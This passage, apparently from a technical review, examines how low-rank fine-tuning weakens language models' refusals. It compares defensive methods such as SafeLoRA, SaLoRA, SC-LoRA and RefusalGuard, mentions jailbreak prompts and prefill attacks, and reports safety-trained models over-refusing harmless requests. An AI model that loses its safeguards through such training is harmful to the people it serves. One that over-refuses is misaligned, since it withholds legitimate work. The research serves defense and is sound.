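| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% → 81.6% | 7.0% → 5.9% | 77.7% → 75.9% | 5.7% → 9.7% |

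SafeLoRA reduced harm in 11 of the 16 combinations. In five of those 11 it was at least as accurate, and in the other six it was less accurate. In the remaining five combinations it was both more harmful and less accurate, though sometimes by very little. The largest reductions in harm came in the Qwen models trained on ARC, but these are hard to count as safety gains because the judge made errors on single-letter answers.

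Vishnubhotla and colleagues also identified SafeLoRA's safest checkpoints. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the safest one gave only 2.5% unsafe answers, but it had lost most of what the adapter learned, with an accuracy of 49.7% compared with the original model's 45.9%. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint kept 97% of the accuracy gain and still gave fewer unsafe answers than the original model, so SafeLoRA can work well, but not reliably.

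### A gradual projection

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replaced SafeLoRA's all-or-nothing step with a gradual one. CSULoRA finds the main output directions and the main input directions of V, keeping enough of each to account for 95% of its squared Frobenius norm. It then splits the adapter's update into four parts: inside both subspaces, inside only the output subspace, inside only the input subspace, and outside both. The first part stays unchanged. CSULoRA multiplies each of the others by

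γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref), where E_ref = E_inside + 0.05 E_total

Here E is the squared Frobenius norm of a given part of the update. E_inside is the same quantity for the part inside both subspaces, and E_total is the same quantity for the whole update. A part therefore shrinks most when its E is large compared with E_inside. A final singular value decomposition restores the adapter's original rank.

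The formula can make an update much shorter even if the subspaces have nothing to do with safety. Suppose each subspace contains a tenth of all directions and the update is unrelated to either. Then 81% of the update's squared length lies outside both subspaces, and γ for that part is about 0.07. Before the final step, the corrected update is about a fifth as long as the original. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues don't report the sizes of their subspaces or how much shorter the updates became.

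They trained rank-16 adapters for two models on instruction-following data with a small share of unsafe examples mixed in. They included the unsafe examples because they had found that purely benign data caused inconsistent damage. They measured task performance with IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit constraints, and the unsafe rate by searching answers to AdvBench requests for refusal phrases.

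| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B, unsafe | Gemma-3-4B, IFEval | Gemma-3-4B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| Plain LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SPLoRA | 81.2% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 50.2% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% | 40.6% | 85.0% | 54.6% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 81.8% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 49.2% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

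SPLoRA (2025) removes the adapter from layers where a distance-based score suggests it harms alignment, and in this test it did so in ten layers. AlignGuard-LoRA (2025) adds penalties during training to limit alignment drift, using the Fisher information matrix to decide which changes to penalize. Neither helped much here, but Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran both with default or recommended settings, and the methods' developers may have designed them for different conditions.

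CSULoRA nearly eliminated unsafe answers in both models. In Llama it kept only 60% of the adapter's gain on IFEval, so some of its safety may have come from undoing the training. In Gemma it scored higher than plain LoRA on IFEval, but so did three other corrected or restricted adapters, which suggests that the plain adapter was stronger than the task required. Multiplying the plain adapter by a constant below 1 might also have improved both safety and IFEval, so CSULoRA's improvement on both in Gemma is not clear evidence for the geometric explanation. The results also come from one training run per method.

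### Keeping adapter outputs away from safety features

SaLoRA's design came from a test of how adapter training changes a model's activations. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) at each layer of Llama-2-chat-7B to tell harmful requests with safe answers from harmless text. When they applied the same probes to versions of the model fine-tuned with adapters of several ranks, accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer.

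This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that classifiers kept working at the last token of the request, because Li and colleagues averaged activations over the text, including the answers. A probe for something unrelated to safety, like the one Cao and colleagues used for request length, would have shown how much of the 10% drop came from changes that aren't specific to safety.

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that the gradient must overlap with safety-related weights when harmless text activates them. The guaranteed overlap is proportional to the smallest singular value of the gradient at the layer's output. If a gradient has nearly all its strength in one or two directions, as Steele observed in adapters, that value is close to zero, so the proof guarantees almost no overlap.

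SaLoRA runs about 300 harmful requests and their safe answers through the original model and collects each layer's outputs. The 32 strongest directions of those outputs form the columns of a matrix U. During training, the layer computes

output = W′x + (I − UUᵀ)BAx

The fixed matrix I − UUᵀ removes the part of the adapter's output along those 32 directions. Because A and B don't start at zero in this method, W′ is the original matrix minus the adapter's starting contribution, so the model initially behaves like the original.

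Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models for one pass through Alpaca, then used Llama Guard 3 to classify their answers to AdvBench requests that had not been used to build U. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers at rank 16, then at rank 32.

| Model | Original | Plain LoRA | SafeLoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 / 31.7 | 15.7 / 14.5 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0 | 15.7 / 13.8 | 10.1 / 9.4 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
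| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 11.7 / 8.7 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 82.5 / 71.7 | 63.0 / 66.7 | 31.7 / 36.5 |

Doubling the rank of a plain adapter made one model less safe and three safer. This comparison is part of the limited evidence on how rank affects refusals. It shows no consistent effect, though both ranks used the same learning rate.

SaLoRA seems to preserve safety better than plain LoRA without learning less. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-chat-7B on common-sense questions at rank 16, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy with no unsafe answers, while plain LoRA averaged 59.2% accuracy with 7.8% unsafe answers. More than half of the accuracy gain came from one test, HellaSwag, but SaLoRA was at least no worse overall. Its unusual starting values don't explain the safety by themselves. PiSSA, which also starts from the strongest directions of the original weights,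 produced at least as many unsafe answers as plain LoRA in all but one of the comparisons on Alpaca and common-sense data at rank 16.

A separate group, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), repeated the comparison on benign data in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They trained rank-32 adapters on Dolly and tested them on 382 AdvBench requests. Each cell shows the percentage of unsafe answers, followed by the loss on held-out Dolly examples.

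| Model | Original | Plain LoRA | SafeLoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 (1.9) | 25.5 (1.2) | 11.0 (1.3) | 8.1 (1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 (3.6) | 24.7 (1.2) | not tested | 3.4 (1.2) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 (2.5) | 21.4 (1.1) | 0.0 (1.2) | 0.0 (1.1) |

SaLoRA matched plain LoRA's Dolly scores to one decimal place in all three models and lost far less safety. This is the best evidence that an adapter can protect refusals from benign fine-tuning without hurting task performance. The evidence is weaker because both groups built U from some AdvBench requests and tested on others, and AdvBench requests closely resemble each other. SaLoRA also did poorly on the contaminated data in *CSULoRA*, where it was less safe than plain LoRA in Gemma. This may be because the test used only 64 safety examples to build U, but an adapter can also learn to comply through directions that U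 doesn't contain.

### Choosing where training starts

SC-LoRA uses examples of both the task and safe behavior to choose an adapter's starting directions. Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, ran 256 task examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests through the model, and computed a matrix for each set that records how strongly the layer's outputs point in every direction. Calling these matrices C_task and C_safe, they took the r strongest eigenvectors of

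(1 − β) C_task − β C_safe

as the columns of a matrix Q. The adapter starts with B = Q and A = QᵀW, and the frozen weights become W − BA. A higher β favors directions that refusals use little. Nothing keeps B inside this subspace once training begins, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint is weak.

The first experiment trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on SamSum dialogue summaries at rank 128. The harmfulness score was 1.10 for SC-LoRA with β = 0.9 and 1.18 for plain LoRA. SC-LoRA also produced slightly better summaries. There was almost no damage to prevent on this benign dataset, since plain LoRA gave the most harmful kind of answer to 8 of 330 requests, compared with 4 for the original model.

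A second experiment used math problems with a small share of harmful examples. It is more informative because Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate for plain LoRA, while all the other adapters in the table used 2 × 10⁻⁵. CorDA, an earlier method, can start from the directions the task uses most or from those the safety examples use least.

| Adapter | Harmfulness score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
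| Plain LoRA, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.12 | 31.7% |
| Plain LoRA, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.28 | 37.7% |
| Plain LoRA, learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 3.16 | 41.9% |
| CorDA, task directions | 4.24 | 43.8% |
| CorDA, directions little used for safety | 1.13 | 40.3% |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.5 | 1.63 | 45.6% |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.9 | 1.14 | 45.3% |

With plain LoRA, more learning came with more harm. SC-LoRA avoided that trade-off, so its safety can't be explained by a failure to learn the task. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 changed only the starting directions and the resulting size of A, and harmfulness fell from 1.63 to 1.14 at nearly the same accuracy. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing direction alone, but it was a single run on contaminated data, and Luo and colleagues don't report the size of the final updates.

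The method also reduced general forgetting when it used factual questions in place of refusals. On three tests of world knowledge, Llama-2-7b averaged 25.8% before math training, 18.3% after training with plain LoRA, and 22.7% after training with SC-LoRA at β = 0.8. SC-LoRA at this setting also did better at math than plain LoRA.

### Penalizing changes to refusal features

*RefusalGuard* describes a method that adds a penalty to training. It leaves all the model's weights frozen and learns small low-rank edits to the activations at selected layers, a technique called representation fine-tuning. If h is an activation before the edit, h̃ the activation after it, and P the projection onto a small subspace associated with refusal, training minimizes

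task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

The penalty applies only to changes the edit makes inside the refusal subspace. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after benign fine-tuning, with the unsafe rate measured on AdvBench.

| Training data | Unsafe, LoRA | Unsafe, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
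| OpenOrca | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

These comparisons change both the kind of fine-tuning and the penalty. Varying only the penalty weight, λ, isolates the penalty's effect. The unsafe rate was 41% at λ = 0, 17% at λ = 0.05 and 7% at λ = 0.5, while the utility scores were 78.1%, 77.6% and 74.9%, respectively. A small penalty thus made the model much safer with little loss of utility. A further test could check whether the same penalty on a random subspace, or on the whole edit, reduces the unsafe rate less. The accuracy figures need some caution because the paper defines exact match as stricter than accuracy but reports higher exact-match scores on GSM8K.

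### Direction or size?

None of these experiments compares its chosen subspace with a random one of equal size, or its restricted adapter with a plain adapter scaled to the same norm. These controls matter because the methods disagree about which directions are safe. SafeLoRA and CSULoRA keep updates inside the directions that alignment changed, on the theory that these are safe, while SaLoRA and RefusalGuard keep updates outside the directions that refusals use. The two rules could both be right, since the first pair derives its subspaces from weights and the second from activations. But if both rules preserve refusals, there is reason to suspect a shared cause, and an obvious candidate is that both shrink the update.

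Shrinkage of the update is a more plausible explanation for the projection methods' results than for those of the other methods. When Ponkshe and colleagues projected fully fine-tuned updates, keeping the strongest alignment directions preserved at least as much harmful behavior as keeping random ones, which adds to the doubt that the choice of directions matters. SafeLoRA and CSULoRA may therefore work by weakening the adapter, which a developer could do more simply by capping alpha.

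The explanation fits SaLoRA less well. Deleting 32 random directions out of 4,096 would remove only 0.8% of the squared length of an unrelated update, so a random control would probably do almost nothing. The choice of directions therefore matters, but that doesn't show they are specific to safety. As with Hossain and colleagues' subspace, some may be directions that the model uses heavily for any text. A better control would build U from ordinary conversations. If that protected refusals equally well, SaLoRA would work by leaving the model's most heavily used features alone, and its benefit would be as much about reducing general forgetting as about preserving safety.

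### Is safety erased or displaced?

Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it. They measured a model's prediction loss on each example in a dataset before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of losses. On harmful content, the correlation was 0.99 with adapters and 0.85 to 0.99 with full fine-tuning. On other kinds of text, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

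The correlation is a poor indicator of refusals, since it stayed above 0.99 in adapter-trained models that gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of harmful requests. The losses are also strangely high. Llama-2-7B's average loss on the harmful content was 11.35 before fine-tuning, whereas guessing evenly among its 32,000 possible tokens would give 10.4. The model should predict ordinary text, harmful or not, at least as well as that. The format of the examples may explain both the high losses and their stability.

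The repair experiment is better evidence. Starting from a fine-tuned model, Bach and colleagues looked for a change that makes harmful text less likely while raising the loss on task data by at most 0.1. They used the direction

H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H is the curvature of the task loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ favors directions in which the task loss is flat. They estimated the curvature from a few hundred task and harmful examples, took g from 50 more harmful ones, and repeated the step three times.

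Unsafe answers fell from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.4% to zero in Llama-2-7B, while the loss on Dolly rose by 0.1 to 0.2. Simpler methods that also suppress harmful text, with what Bach and colleagues call comparable update budgets, left Llama-3.1-8B at 22% to 27% and harmed its general ability more. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing updates of equal size, and its results suggest that the direction of a repair matters. However, the budget limits only the increase in task loss, so the updates may still differ in norm.

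The repair gives the model no examples of refusals, so a model that starts refusing again must have kept some ability to refuse. With an adapter, this is almost guaranteed, because the original weights are frozen and deleting the adapter would bring back every refusal. Each repair step also shrinks the adapter's weights slightly, so part of the recovery may come from undoing the fine-tuning. In Qwen, the correlation with the original model's losses on Dolly rose from 0.01 to 0.46 during the repair, which is consistent with this explanation.

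Full fine-tuning is the harder test because it overwrites the original weights. In that setting, the repair cut unsafe answers from 52.0% to 22.5% in Llama-2-7B and from 42.0% to 10.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, with little or no loss on general benchmarks. Much of the refusal behavior was evidently still recoverable, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples restored refusals. These results don't show that the behavior had moved to a particular region of the weights.

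The repaired behavior was also less robust than the original. When Bach and colleagues supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the original Llama-3.1-8B completed it harmfully 47.4% of the time. The rate was 78.4% after plain LoRA, 73.4% with SafeLoRA, 69.3% with SaLoRA and 63.0% after the repair. SafeLoRA, SaLoRA and the repair had all brought the model much closer to its original unsafe rate on ordinary requests, so they seem to protect its tendency to begin with a refusal better than its ability to stop once it has started to comply.

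## Training safety in with low-rank adapters

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. That training often weakens refusals, so developers may add safety training afterwards, which can make the model worse at reasoning. This is the reverse of the usual problem, in which training on a new task weakens safety. If low-rank updates protect what a model could already do, safety training with adapters should damage reasoning less than full fine-tuning would.

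### Refusal training for reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. Every training example paired a harmful request with the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and adapter training for ten. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' answers to 310 harmful requests, and measured reasoning with four tests of competition math, science and coding.

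Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate. With rank-4 adapters, the best 7B checkpoints matched or slightly beat the original model on three of the four reasoning tests and did slightly worse on the science test. Their share of safe answers was about 3 percentage points lower than with full fine-tuning. At 14B, the adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and slightly reduced their accuracy.

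An early version of the paper compared ranks 1, 4, 8 and 64 on the 14B model. Reasoning generally declined as rank rose, though barely between ranks 1 and 8, and safety fell noticeably between ranks 4 and 64. The revised paper concludes that rank 1 is enough for the best reasoning and safety. This sweep isolates the effect of rank better than most because α stayed at 16 and the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵, which by Chen and colleagues' formula keeps the change per step about constant across ranks.

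The comparison with full fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Adapters usually need a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but both used the same one, so the fully fine-tuned models may have been badly overtrained. Some of their lost accuracy also came from refusals rather than worse reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused harmless coding problems unless the test setup forced it to begin writing code.

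They didn't measure how often the adapter-trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two other safety training methods raised this rate in the same 7B model from 1.6% to 36.4% and 41.2%.

### Where the adapter goes

Each feedforward block in these models has three matrices. The gate and up projections expand the activations, and the down projection compresses the result. Xue and Mirzasoleiman put rank-1 adapters on one type at a time. Adapting only the up projection worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on coding, while adapting only the down projection worked noticeably worse. In an earlier test, also adapting the attention matrices had made no clear difference.

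They then adapted the up projections in only 16 of the 14B model's 48 layers. Adapting layers 17 to 32 gave a better trade-off than adapting layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. It matched adapting every layer on math and science and was slightly behind on coding.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, investigated which weights in finished models are responsible for refusals by copying weights from a safety-trained model into its less safe counterpart. One pair was the same 7B reasoning model and a safety-trained version of it. They tested the hybrids on requests that only the safety-trained model had refused, 30 from each of three benchmarks. Copying the feedforward weights restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals on the three benchmarks, while copying the attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10. Copying the feedforward weights also made the model refuse 11 of the 30 harmless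 requests that the safety-trained model had wrongly refused.

The feedforward matrices hold several times as many weights as the attention matrices, which could account for much of the difference. The findings on depth agree only loosely. In models with 28 or 32 layers, Zong and colleagues added feedforward blocks one at a time, and layers 8 to 11 always came first. These correspond to roughly layers 12 to 20 of a 48-layer model, most of which fall in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's less successful early range rather than their middle one. Adding further blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks don't act independently.

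### What spare rank does to an existing ability

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory of how low rank could protect reasoning. Suppose a model performs a base task by multiplying its inputs by a matrix Θ_base, and must learn a new task that requires Θ_new. Suppose also that the inputs to the two tasks lie in perpendicular subspaces, apart from a little noise. A model that used the sum Θ_base + Θ_new would then perform both tasks almost perfectly.

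The new task's inputs contain slight noise along the base task's directions, and the old weights turn that noise into errors. When the model trains only on the new task, deleting the old weights therefore lowers the loss a little further. If full fine-tuning runs to convergence, it ends at Θ_new alone. The loss on the base task is then at least C, the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

An adapter of rank r can't delete everything. If Θ_new has rank r_new, training uses that many directions to learn the new task, provided that the task's signal is strong enough relative to the noise. Any spare directions, Δ = r − r_new, go to deleting the Δ strongest directions of Θ_base. This gives the bound

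base loss ≤ C × Δ / s(Θ_base) + a small term

where s is the stable rank, which is low when a few directions hold most of a matrix's strength. The most damage that spare rank can do is thus inversely proportional to the stable rank of the old ability. If the new task has rank 1 and the adapter rank 5, the loss is at most 4% of C for a base task with a stable rank of 100, but can reach 80% for one with a stable rank of 5. An adapter with too little rank has the opposite problem, since its loss on the new task is at least C × (1 − r/s(Θ_new)).

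In simulations where the new task had a stable rank of 1.2, no adapter rank did well on both tasks when the base task's stable rank was also 1.2. When the base task's stable rank was 15.5, a narrow range of adapter ranks did well on both, and when it was 118.5, a wide range did.

The theorem describes the end of training, which real fine-tuning may never approach. In this model, gradient descent learns the new task at a speed proportional to the signal's variance and deletes the old one at a speed proportional to the noise's variance. If the signal's standard deviation is ten times the noise's, deleting the old task takes about 100 times as long as learning the new one. Full fine-tuning that stopped once it had learned the new task would then keep nearly all of the old one.

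Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning is complex and therefore probably high-rank, while refusal is low-rank. To test this, they gave refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and measured its ability with three language-understanding tests. The adapter's advantage disappeared. They suggest that following instructions is a lower-rank ability than reasoning, but they didn't measure the rank of either. The model was also far smaller and the tests were different, so there could be other explanations.

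### Safety adapters for chat models

Larger chat models don't show the same exception. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned instruction-following models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get around refusals) paired with safe answers. They also tried full fine-tuning on these examples mixed with 12,000 general ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak and accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and MATH-500.

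| Model | Training | Unsafe | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| | Adapter, safety data | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| | Adapter, safety data | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
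| Mistral-7B | None | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 29.4 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| | Adapter, safety data | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

In Llama, the adapter removed nearly all unsafe answers and lowered the MMLU score by only one point. Full fine-tuning on the same data cut the score to 9.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to choose an answer. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that such models frequently refused harmless requests. As with the reasoning models, much of the apparent forgetting is excessive refusal.

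Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ for adapters, so a shared rate can't explain their result. But they report only final models, and among models trained on safety data alone, the fully fine-tuned ones ended at least slightly safer than the adapter-trained ones. An earlier full fine-tuning checkpoint that was only as safe as the adapter-trained model might have kept more ability. With DPO, adapter training produced clearly less safe models than full fine-tuning on the same data. In Qwen2.5-7B, 29.4% of answers were unsafe after adapter training and 16.0% after full fine-tuning.

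Mou and colleagues attribute the adapters' preserved ability to updates that were closer to orthogonal to the original weights. They compared the eight main input directions of each update with those of the original matrix. The highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The adapters didn't preserve ability by changing the weights less, because their updates had larger Frobenius norms than those of full fine-tuning in most layers.

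An adapter's low similarity may come from the random initialization of A, because the input directions of its update always lie in the space spanned by A's rows. The highest similarity among thousands of random pairs of directions in 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.06, so an adapter whose A moved little would score below 0.1 whatever it learned. Adapters trained on finance and code scored higher and damaged general ability more, which suggests that the data matter too. Even so, the update uses only eight input directions, a small fraction of the thousands that the full matrix responds to.

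Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that adapters overlap less with the original weights, and tried to reduce the overlap further. After training, they removed the part of the update along the original matrix's 64 strongest input and output directions. This lowered safety until they scaled up the rest of the update. The modified adapter did slightly better than a plain one on math and science but had mixed results on coding, so overlap with the strongest directions probably explains little of the damage.

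The effect of rank also differed between the two studies. Mou and colleagues found that very high ranks slightly weakened the safety gain, while very low ranks reduced general ability slightly more. Their 14B chat model did best at rank 16. The theorem predicts that lower ranks protect ability better, as long as they are high enough to learn refusals.

### When safety is the ability at risk

The same bound may explain why benign fine-tuning might damage safety more than it damages reasoning. This is an inference from Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theorem, not a conclusion they draw. Suppose safety is the base task and a rank-16 adapter learns a harmless task that needs only 14 directions. If safety has a stable rank of 4, the two spare directions can cause a loss of up to half of C. If the base task is instead reasoning with a stable rank of 100, the limit is 2% of C.

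A higher limit on damage doesn't mean that more damage will occur. Drawing that conclusion requires the paper's lower bound, under which the loss is at least C × Δ divided by the ordinary rank of Θ_base. If safety uses exactly four directions, two spare ones destroy at least half of it. If safety uses a few strong directions and hundreds of weak ones, its stable rank is still low, but its ordinary rank is in the hundreds, so the guaranteed minimum damage is close to zero.

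The theorem also treats the whole starting matrix as one ability, whereas a real model's matrices serve both safety and everything else. Spare rank would delete the strongest directions first, whichever ability they belonged to. Suppose reasoning uses 100 directions of strength 1 and safety uses four separate directions. If the safety directions have strength 5, four spare directions erase safety and leave reasoning intact. If they have strength 0.5, safety survives until the adapter has more than 100 spare directions. Having few directions therefore makes safety fragile only if those directions are also strong.

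Several other assumptions have to carry over from the theorem:

- Harmless prompts activate the safety directions only slightly, as noise unrelated to the new task.
- Training continues long enough for that noise to matter.
- A linear model with squared error is a fair stand-in for a language model.
- The adapter actually uses its spare rank. If its effective rank stays near 1, as Steele observed, the extra directions do nothing.

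Direct evidence on how adapter rank affects safety loss is scarce. In the plain adapters that Li and colleagues trained on Alpaca, doubling the rank from 16 to 32 had no consistent effect on safety. *SPQR* (2025) reports that raising the rank from 4 to 16 caused more safety loss during benign fine-tuning, but it tested text-to-image models. A more direct test would merge a rank-1 refusal adapter into a model, fine-tune the result on harmless data at several ranks, and compare refusals at equal task accuracy.

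### Adding a behavior is not locating it

The inference also depends on safety being low-rank. *LoX* (2025) provides some support for this. Adding only the three strongest directions of each matrix's alignment update to a base model reduced successful attacks to zero in most of the models tested, though one Llama model needed six.

However, low rank may partly reflect the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces low rank to refusals that begin with the same few words, and finds that more varied openings are associated with higher stable ranks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's training examples all began with the same sentence. A rank-1 adapter may have been enough because the new behavior was so uniform, and safety training with more varied answers might need a higher rank.

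Reasoning, supposedly the high-rank ability, is also easy to add with a low-rank adapter. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. A rank-1 adapter raised the model's score on competition math from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full fine-tuning. Across three tests, the adapter achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a rank-32 adapter trained on 100 problems matched the math accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. If every ability that is easy to add this way were low-rank, reasoning would be low-rank too, and the theorem would no longer explain why reasoning survives safety training.

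A small update can have a large effect by reactivating a mechanism the model already has. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them, and that adapters on a few layers can restore them. According to *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), many poorly aligned reasoning models detect harmful requests and keep a strong internal refusal signal during reasoning, but lose it just before they answer. Adding one direction might be enough to restore that signal.

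The rank of a safety adapter measures only how much has to change to produce the behavior, which may use much more of the network. A rank-1 adapter that restores refusals may rely on thousands of existing directions to recognize a harmful request and write the reply, and ordinary tasks may need many of the same directions. This possibility is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to find a separate safety subspace. It also weakens the inference from low rank to fragility, which depends on the rank of the whole safety mechanism.

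## Choosing rank, scaling and learning rate

Anyone who fine-tunes a safety-trained model on harmless data has to choose a rank, an alpha, a learning rate and a number of epochs. Tests of refusals directly support some of these choices, but the evidence for others covers only task loss or general forgetting.

| Step | What the supporting evidence measured |
|---|---|
| 1. Set a target for task accuracy and test the original model's safety | Safety |
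| 2. Choose a moderate rank and keep alpha fixed | Task loss only |
| 3. Use the lowest learning rate that reaches the target | Safety and general forgetting |
| 4. Save a checkpoint after every epoch and test each one | Safety, with conflicting results |
| 5. Weaken the adapter if it exceeds its intruder thresholds | General forgetting only |
| 6. Repeat the safety tests with other judges and seeds | Safety |
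| 7. Test again after every merge | Safety |

### Why rank alone is a poor safety setting

According to Chen and colleagues' formula, with the usual multiplier of α/r, each training step changes a layer's output in proportion to αη², where η is the learning rate. Rank therefore doesn't determine how strongly an adapter changes the model, and doubling the learning rate has the same effect as quadrupling α.

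Developers who set α = 2r and raise the rank from 16 to 64 also make the adapter four times as strong per step. Capping the rank at 16 would prevent this but still allow a learning rate high enough to do the same damage. The number of steps also matters, because the changes accumulate.

Keeping refusals doesn't require a low rank either. Kim and colleagues preserved most refusals in full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit rank, by using better training settings.

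### Start with a target for accuracy

Safety comparisons should use models that have learned the task equally well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that developers normally choose settings by accuracy on held-out examples, and argue that safety researchers should do the same instead of picking settings arbitrarily.

One way to choose a checkpoint is to set the minimum accuracy the application needs, discard every checkpoint below it, and compare safety among the rest. If that minimum isn't clear in advance, one point below the best accuracy found is a reasonable substitute. The original model should go through all the same safety tests before training, because a 7% rate of unsafe answers after training could be higher or lower than the original rate.

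The safest of twenty checkpoints will probably look safer than it is, because some of its advantage will be luck. With 240 harmful requests and a true unsafe rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about three percentage points. A second set of requests is therefore worth keeping to test the chosen checkpoint.

When a task has no checkable answers, the obvious alternative is validation loss (the prediction loss on held-out task examples). In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested whether validation loss tracks answer quality on real tasks from four companies. For a given model, dataset and training method, runs with lower loss generally produced better answers, with rank correlations between loss and quality of −0.38 to −0.88. The relation did not hold between model families or when they varied the number of epochs.

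### Rank and alpha

O'Neill and colleagues also varied rank and α in adapters for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They trained on 5,000 examples from each of two tasks for one epoch, always with a learning rate of 10⁻³. The table shows how validation loss differed from that of a rank-64 adapter with α = 32. A loss difference of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 1% in perplexity.

| Rank | Alpha | Difference in validation loss |
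|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | +0.006 to +0.010 |
| 16 | 32 | +0.003 to +0.006 |
| 32 | 32 | +0.0009 to +0.0028 |
| 128 | 32 | −0.0008 to +0.0004 |
| 64 | 16 | +0.0022 to +0.0082 |
| 64 | 64 | +0.0009 to +0.0037 |

Raising the rank helped up to about 64, but perplexity was only 1% worse even at rank 8. This comparison of ranks is fairer than most because alpha stayed fixed.

The result for alpha is less informative because O'Neill and colleagues chose their learning rate using α = 32, which put other values of alpha at a disadvantage. By the formula, an adapter with α = 64 should do about as well at a learning rate roughly 30% lower. They acknowledge that they didn't vary rank and learning rate together or evaluate the answers of these particular models. They also didn't test refusals in any model.

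On this evidence, rank 32 with α = 32 is a sensible starting point, and a higher rank makes sense only if the adapter can't reach the accuracy target. Keeping α fixed while changing the rank makes the runs easier to compare but has no known safety benefit.

### Learning rate

O'Neill and colleagues found that a learning rate of about 10⁻³ gave the lowest task loss for adapters in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. At that rate and with α = 32, αη² is about 1.6 times as large as in the rank-256 Mistral run where Xie and Alanwar found intruder dimensions in 91% of the weight matrices. The models and the number of steps differed, so the same damage may not follow, but the lowest task loss doesn't imply that a setting does little damage.

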